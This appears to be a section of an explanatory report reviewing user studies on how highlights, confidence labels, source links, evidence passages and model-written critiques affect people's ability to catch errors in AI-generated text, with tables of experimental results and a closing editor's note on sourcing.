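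The score for highlighting was low, though not significantly worse than the score for plain text. Given the size of the groups and the spread of their scores, the true effect of highlighting was probably between a loss of 27 percentage points and a gain of three. A large benefit is therefore unlikely in this task, even though every highlight was right. Someone who rejected the highlighted statements and accepted all the others would have scored close to 100%.

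One possible reason is that highlights made people less likely to check. People opened the Wikipedia page in 37% of cases with highlights, compared with 58% with plain text. The differences in link use between the groups were not significant, but people in the medical experiment also opened fewer links when they saw step-level cues. Another possibility is that people noticed the highlights but didn't treat them as a reason to reject a statement.

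The test favoured removal because the researchers took each test statement from the original biography, so readers of the shortened version could reject anything they didn't remember seeing. The result shows that removal can stop readers from believing a false claim, which is what most readers need, but not that these readers were better at finding errors.

With a real checker, removing flagged claims would also remove correct information. In the earlier example of a 200-claim report with 24 flags, it would delete about 19 supported claims. Readers can look up a wrongly flagged claim and keep it, but if the claim is removed, they can't tell what is missing. Participants in the experiment saw a short mark wherever text had been removed. They didn't rate the shortened biographies as significantly less complete, but they knew almost nothing about the people described, so they had little chance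 of noticing an important omission.

Making a claim vague keeps more of the text. If the chatbot wrote that the county inspects the Harrow Bridge "regularly", it would drop the wrong interval and keep a useful fact. This doesn't work for the invented closure. "Workers once closed it for repairs" is harder to disprove than the original sentence, but the documents still don't support it. Do and Geyer note that completely wrong claims may need more drastic changes than slightly wrong ones. They also corrected the vague sentences by hand before the experiment, which a product couldn't do for every answer.

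They say their findings don't apply to high-stakes decisions that need human oversight. As a compromise, they suggest letting readers reveal the hidden text by hovering over the answer, but their experiment didn't test this.

### What the label says

A mark also needs a written explanation, beside the text or in a key. Warren and colleagues asked eight people aged 16 to 29 what they understood by an AI system's "confidence". Some took it to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One person assumed high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, so they wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the same interview.

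The researchers then tested confidence indicators in an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers had no indicator. Others had a high- or low-confidence label, a similar message in a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, or source icons with a sentence about how well the sources agreed. The researchers put high- and low-confidence indicators on both right and wrong answers.

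These indicators, which were unrelated to whether an answer was right, had small effects. People rated the accuracy of answers at an average of 3.77 out of 5 when the indicator showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. The same people's ratings differed by about as much between right answers (3.77) and wrong ones (3.62).

The form of the indicator made little difference, though people trusted the chatbot slightly more with a "high" or "low" label than with a percentage. But most of the interviewees had preferred percentages because they seemed more exact. Both results describe people's opinions rather than their decisions.

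After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, trust no longer differed significantly between the indicators. Someone who knows that an answer is wrong doesn't need a label to judge it. Indicators could still help readers of AI-written reports, who are seldom told for certain whether a claim is right.

"No support found" is less ambiguous than "low confidence" because it describes the result of a search. Readers might still think it means the claim is false, and these studies don't compare how the two labels affect what people check. The cards in *U-Lens* give more detail by explaining what might be wrong, but the experiment tested them only together with the shorter list and finer marks.

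For *HILL* (2024), Leiser, Knaeble and colleagues built an early prototype that highlighted suspected errors in ChatGPT's answers. To choose its features, they showed nine people mock-ups of 17 possible features and asked which were most helpful. Six named links to sources and five named a slider for setting the minimum confidence. Nobody named a general disclaimer, and one person said it didn't help because they already knew to be careful. Yet general warnings raised detection in Nahar's 2024 experiment and improved people's use of advice on the logic questions, so people may be poor judges of which warnings affect them.

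### Choosing by behaviour or by preference

Choosing a design by what people do can therefore give a different answer from choosing by what they say.

| Design choice | What people did | What people said |
|---|---|---|
| Short list with explanations, instead of a label on every sentence | Wasted fewer checks and finished sooner | Found it less effort, but some felt they lost the overall picture |
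| Colour on everything, instead of only on doubtful parts | Made about as many correct choices | Preferred colour on every phrase |
| Removing doubtful claims or making them vague, instead of highlighting them | Judged more statements correctly, with a perfect checker | Trusted the AI system more |
| Percentages, instead of high or low labels | Not measured | Preferred percentages in interviews, but trusted labels slightly more in the experiment |
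| A general warning, instead of none | Detected more errors in short answers | Didn't name it among the most helpful features |

The short list has the most direct behavioural evidence for long answers, but that evidence comes from a small study with no plain-text group. The evidence for removing claims depends on a checker that never makes mistakes. The evidence on colour and wording is mostly about preference, except for the finding that people get used to a warning more slowly when its appearance changes.

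The study of programmers suggested that where the marks fall may matter more than how they look. A designer could reasonably show a short list of the checker's most reliable flags, state plainly what each check found, and leave the rest of the text in place. Readers would still have to find the errors that weren't on the list, and none of these design experiments measured how many of those errors readers found.

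## Does showing the evidence work better than showing a verdict?

A flag gives readers a verdict and leaves them to find out whether it is right. An interface can instead show them something to judge the claim with, such as a link to a source, the passage that should support the claim, or a written criticism. Showing the passage has worked best so far. People who saw it checked AI-written text faster than people who had to search the whole source, and judged the text at least as accurately. Links to whole pages helped less, partly because most people didn't open them. Showing people an AI system's reasons for believing an answer made them miss errors.

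### How often readers open a source

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its results. People clicked a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to those pages. The true rate may be slightly higher, because the researchers counted only the first three sources and collected the pages in April, by which time some summaries may have changed. Most of these people probably wanted a quick answer, and readers with a reason to doubt a claim might click more often.

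People click more in experiments. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people AI answers to difficult questions, half of which came with three links. When links were available, people opened at least one in 26% of cases, but 189 people never opened any and 45 opened one every time. The rate was 64% in a preliminary study in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. People may check more when they know a researcher is watching.

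Opening rates were much higher when the evidence was on the same page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict. Participants could open two boxes on the screen to see the documents behind each verdict. Most (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants also had a reason to look, because they had to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

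People checked the documents less when they also saw an explanation. Among people who saw only the verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that also saw different kinds of AI-written explanation. People in the medical experiment also opened fewer links when they saw step-level cues. But the groups in the fact-checking experiment did not differ significantly in how often they used wrong verdicts, so people who read less may still have read enough. Because everyone in that experiment could open the documents, it can't show how much the documents improved decisions.

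### Links, explanations and contradictions

Kim and colleagues compared answers with and without sources. Each question had two possible answers, and most people in a pilot test had chosen the wrong one. One question asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each participant saw eight answers from a fictional AI system, four of them wrong. The sources were real and mostly accurate.

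| What came with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers rejected | Seconds spent on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% | 53 |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% | 63 |
| Sources | 73% | 32% | 83 |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 23% | 86 |

Sources improved people's judgement of both right and wrong answers. Explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. When an answer had both sources and an explanation, people rejected only slightly more wrong answers than when it had neither.

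Even with sources alone, people accepted 68% of the wrong answers. Some of this is because they didn't open the links. When a wrong answer came with sources, people rejected it 37% of the time if they opened a link and 24% if they didn't. They chose whether to open one, so part of the difference may be that more careful people were more likely to do so. But people who opened a source still accepted most of the wrong answers. Each link leads to a whole page, and they may not have found the relevant sentence.

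Three of the 12 explanations written for wrong answers also contained evidence against the answer, because they were inconsistent. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People often missed or ignored these conflicts. They rejected only 30% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations, compared with 17% of those with consistent ones. With only three such questions, the difference could be due to the questions themselves. It still suggests that software could help by highlighting statements that conflict, which it could do without consulting any outside source.

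### Passages and AI explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether people check better with the relevant passages than with a whole document. They had 162 people check details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, about 30% of which were wrong. A wrong answer might place a Scottish study in Canada or misreport how much a conservation measure had helped.

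One group had the full article, a second saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model. The table gives the average time for correct judgements. The other two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| Material shown | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | Seconds per answer |
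|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 91% | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 81% | 84% | 33 |
| AI explanation | 40% | 98% | 25 |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (86%, 83% and 81%), but they differed greatly in how many errors they caught. People with explanations accepted nearly every answer, which was the correct decision for 70% of the answers, but they missed most of the errors. They were as confident in their judgements as the other two groups, and they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more than those groups did.

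The instructions help explain this result. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but they prompted that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway, but it must often have defended one. The experiment therefore shows what happens when readers believe a checker that approves many errors. A model told to look for errors would probably have done less harm.

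People who saw the paragraphs also rejected more of the right answers, about 16% compared with 9% for people with the full article. This happened mainly with lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of a text. If the three paragraphs left out part of the support, some people may have decided there was none. At these rates, someone using the paragraphs to check a 200-claim report with six unsupported claims would catch about five and wrongly reject about 31 sound claims. With the full sources, they would catch about four and wrongly reject about 18. A button that opens the full document at the passage could reduce these wrong rejections.

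The researchers excluded people who mostly didn't look at the material, so these figures describe readers who use the evidence they have, which many readers of a report wouldn't do.

#### Evidence without the AI's opinion

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) bears more directly on what to show beside a flag. The researchers built an AI checker that split sentences written by Google's Gemini into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They then tested ten versions of an assistant that showed human raters different parts of this output.

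The researchers focused on the 280 of 1,918 sentences for which the checker's confidence was lowest. The checker judged 60.5% of these correctly, while human raters working without it judged 71.3% correctly by majority verdict. When raters saw the checker's verdict, confidence and explanation, they followed it too readily. When they saw only search results and quotations, they did better where the checker was right and no worse where it was wrong.

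Combining the checker's verdicts on the other sentences with these raters' verdicts on the doubtful ones gave 91.3% accuracy over the whole set, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help. This implies that evidence raised the raters' accuracy on the doubtful sentences from about 71% to about 85%, although practice may have contributed. As the raters gained experience, the evidence stopped helping them, and the versions that pushed them towards a verdict made them worse. Evidence may therefore help people most when they are new to checking.

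### Linking a phrase to its source

When readers are shown a retrieved paragraph, they still have to find the relevant line. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) instead linked individual phrases in an AI-written summary of a medical note to the matching words in the note. The software showed the summary and note side by side, and pointing at a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching words in the note.

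Twenty people, many of them from a hospital patients' council, answered questions about summaries containing errors that GPT-4 had actually made. They had the links for half of the questions. Each question had five options, any number of which could be correct, so a guess would almost never be right.

With links, people answered 28 of 40 questions correctly (70%), compared with 5 of 40 (12.5%) without links. They were also faster with links, averaging 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9. On summaries that doctors had already verified, people answered 90% correctly with links and 75% without, but this difference could be due to chance.

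This is the largest benefit in any of the experiments on evidence, but the questions helped to produce it. Kambhamettu and colleagues wrote questions that people could answer correctly only by noticing the conflict between the summary and the note. Readers knew from the question roughly where to look, and the link took them to the right line. Someone reading a summary for its content has no such question to guide them. The notes were short, though, typically about 300 words, so the links might save more time in a long document, where the matching line is harder to find.

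The links were mostly reliable. Doctors reviewed 159 of them and judged 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. The summary's linked phrases were pale blue from the start, so an invented phrase could stand out by having no colour, whereas flags usually mark the suspect text itself. But a wrong link could colour an invented claim blue too, and the researchers warn that readers might then trust it too much.

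*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) describes SymGen, a method that has the model insert references as it writes. Each reference points to a specific field in a data source, such as the score in a table of basketball results. People who could see these references took about 20% less time to decide whether a text was correct (1.98 minutes instead of 2.50). They also found the work easier and were slightly more confident. Speed and confidence are weak evidence that people check well, since the group that saw AI explanations in the data-extraction experiment was the fastest but missed the most errors.

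SymGen's links show which field a figure came from, but not whether the sentence around it is right. If a model correctly takes "412 metres" from a table but calls it the height of the Harrow Bridge, the reader still has to notice that "height" is wrong.

### Highlights that make wrong answers look supported

*HoT* (Highlighted Chain of Thought) has a model mark the important facts in a question and then mark where its answer uses them. Matching facts appear in the same colour. The same model writes the answer and chooses the highlights, so the highlights are its own labels for where it used each fact, with no separate check of the reasoning.

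The researchers gave each of 63 students ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions and two minutes to judge each answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, while others saw the same text without them.

| Measure | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, in seconds | 47.3 | 62.4 |
| Right answers judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
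| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students with highlights finished in 24% less time and accepted more answers, both right and wrong. The harm is better established than the benefit. Accuracy on wrong answers probably fell by between about 4 and 30 percentage points, assuming the groups were equal in size and the published spreads describe differences between students. The six-point gain on right answers could easily be due to chance.

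The paper estimates that highlights would still improve overall accuracy on ordinary data sets, because models are right more often than wrong. On these figures, highlights improve accuracy when more than about 75% of the answers are right. But overall accuracy includes the correct answers people accept, as well as the errors they find. If people behaved the same way however rare errors were, they would find 55 of every 100 errors with the highlights and 72 without them.

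In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people to find mistakes in solutions to school maths problems. People who read plain text found 73.5% of the errors. Those who saw the solution one step at a time, with each quantity in the same colour wherever it appeared, found 80.6%. People found 82.5% with a version that looked like computer code and 85.6% with a diagram. They were also slightly faster with all three alternatives than with plain text.

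These displays helped people follow a number from step to step and see where it changed. The colours in *HoT* linked the answer to facts in the question, but the reasoning can be wrong even when a solution uses all the right facts. The errors also differed, as Zhou and colleagues used solutions with a mistake planted in a particular step, and about 90% of the solutions in their collection had one. People would have scored well in that test by becoming more suspicious of everything, and badly by becoming more trusting.

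A source link could mislead readers in the same way as the highlights in *HoT*. Suppose an interface uses the same colour for the claim "The county inspects it every two years" and the corresponding line in the inspection schedule, which lists an interval of three years. A reader who compares the two lines will see the discrepancy, but one who notices only the matching colours may assume the claim is confirmed. The same person may do either, depending on how much time they have.

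### Written criticisms

Readers can learn from a written critique what may be wrong with a claim. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that people who read model-written critiques of summaries caught about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. Those models were far weaker than today's, so critiques should now identify more real flaws. The flaws they miss are probably also harder for a reader to see.

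Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT, a 2024 OpenAI model trained to criticise AI output, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than it did alone. Such a critic can still help a reader who only wants to catch more errors, but the lack of improvement over the critic alone matters more if the reader is there to correct its mistakes.

Criticism may also make readers reject correct claims. Jain and colleagues cite experiments in which contrastive explanations, which give reasons for and against an answer, made people less likely to accept wrong answers but more likely to reject right ones. The highlights in the logic experiment may have had a similar effect. Wrong criticism would presumably make readers reject even more correct claims, just as explanations led people to accept errors in the data-extraction study. None of these experiments measured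 how often wrong criticism persuades someone to delete a correct claim.

Vague criticisms may have little effect. Warren and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation, one of which listed the parts of the evidence that supported or conflicted with the AI's verdict. People used 32% of the wrong verdicts when they saw these lists, 39% with an ordinary explanation and 36% with neither, but the differences were not significant. Some people found the lists confusing. One list, about whether a windmill can repay the energy used to build it, matched the words "expended to" in a document with "invested in building" in the claim, which seems hard for a reader to use.

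A useful criticism would quote the evidence it relies on. A reader can confirm "The schedule gives the interval as three years" in a few seconds if the schedule is beside it. A criticism such as "This interval may be inaccurate" gives the reader little more than a flag would, unless it also suggests a way to check, as the cards in *U-Lens* did.

### When a flag and its evidence belong together

Reading evidence takes time, and flags can reduce it by helping readers choose which claims to check. People who saw retrieved paragraphs took 33 seconds per claim. At that speed, checking all 200 claims in a report would take 110 minutes. Checking only the 24 flagged claims in the earlier example would take about 13 minutes, compared with 48 minutes at two minutes per claim.

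Faster checks also make less accurate flags worth following. For a reader who would spend five minutes to avoid one error, cutting a check from two minutes to 33 seconds lowers the share of flags that must be right from 40% to 11%. The checker in that example, with about 20% of its flags right, would then be worth using. These times come from short news articles and will be longer for technical sources, but showing the evidence should still lower the required accuracy wherever it saves the reader a search.

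What to show depends on why the checker raised the flag. If a source conflicts with the claim, the interface should show the conflicting line. If the checker found no support, the interface can show the closest passages and name the documents it searched. For a claim that the Harrow Bridge closed for repairs in 1987, the reader would see a county page about the bridge's opening and its lanes, with nothing about repairs. The reader can then judge whether the claim is probably invented or the checker searched the wrong documents.

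The results from Jain's raters suggest hiding the checker's reasoning at least until the reader has seen the evidence. A flag is still a verdict, and readers can delete a sound claim because of it. But "no support found" at least prompts them to check. An explanation of why a claim is supported gives them a reason to stop checking, and in the data-extraction study, people who read such explanations missed most of the errors.

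Evidence can also expose errors that a checker misses, if readers look at it. The checker that passed "every two years" had presumably found the inspection schedule and misjudged it. A reader who could open the schedule from the unflagged sentence would see the mistake at once. But readers have no reason to check an unflagged sentence, and most people don't open links even when an answer is wrong. The combined system that Jain and colleagues tested had the same weakness. Going by their published accuracy rates, about three-quarters of its remaining mistakes were in sentences where the checker was confident and no rater looked at the evidence.

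<!-- Note for the editor: the sentence on Saunders and colleagues (2022) rests only on the commissioning brief and needs a source. No page was available on newer critique studies or on the effect of wrong critiques; the account of CriticGPT comes from Jain and colleagues. The page on SymGen gave no accuracy figures, so only time, effort and confidence are reported. -->
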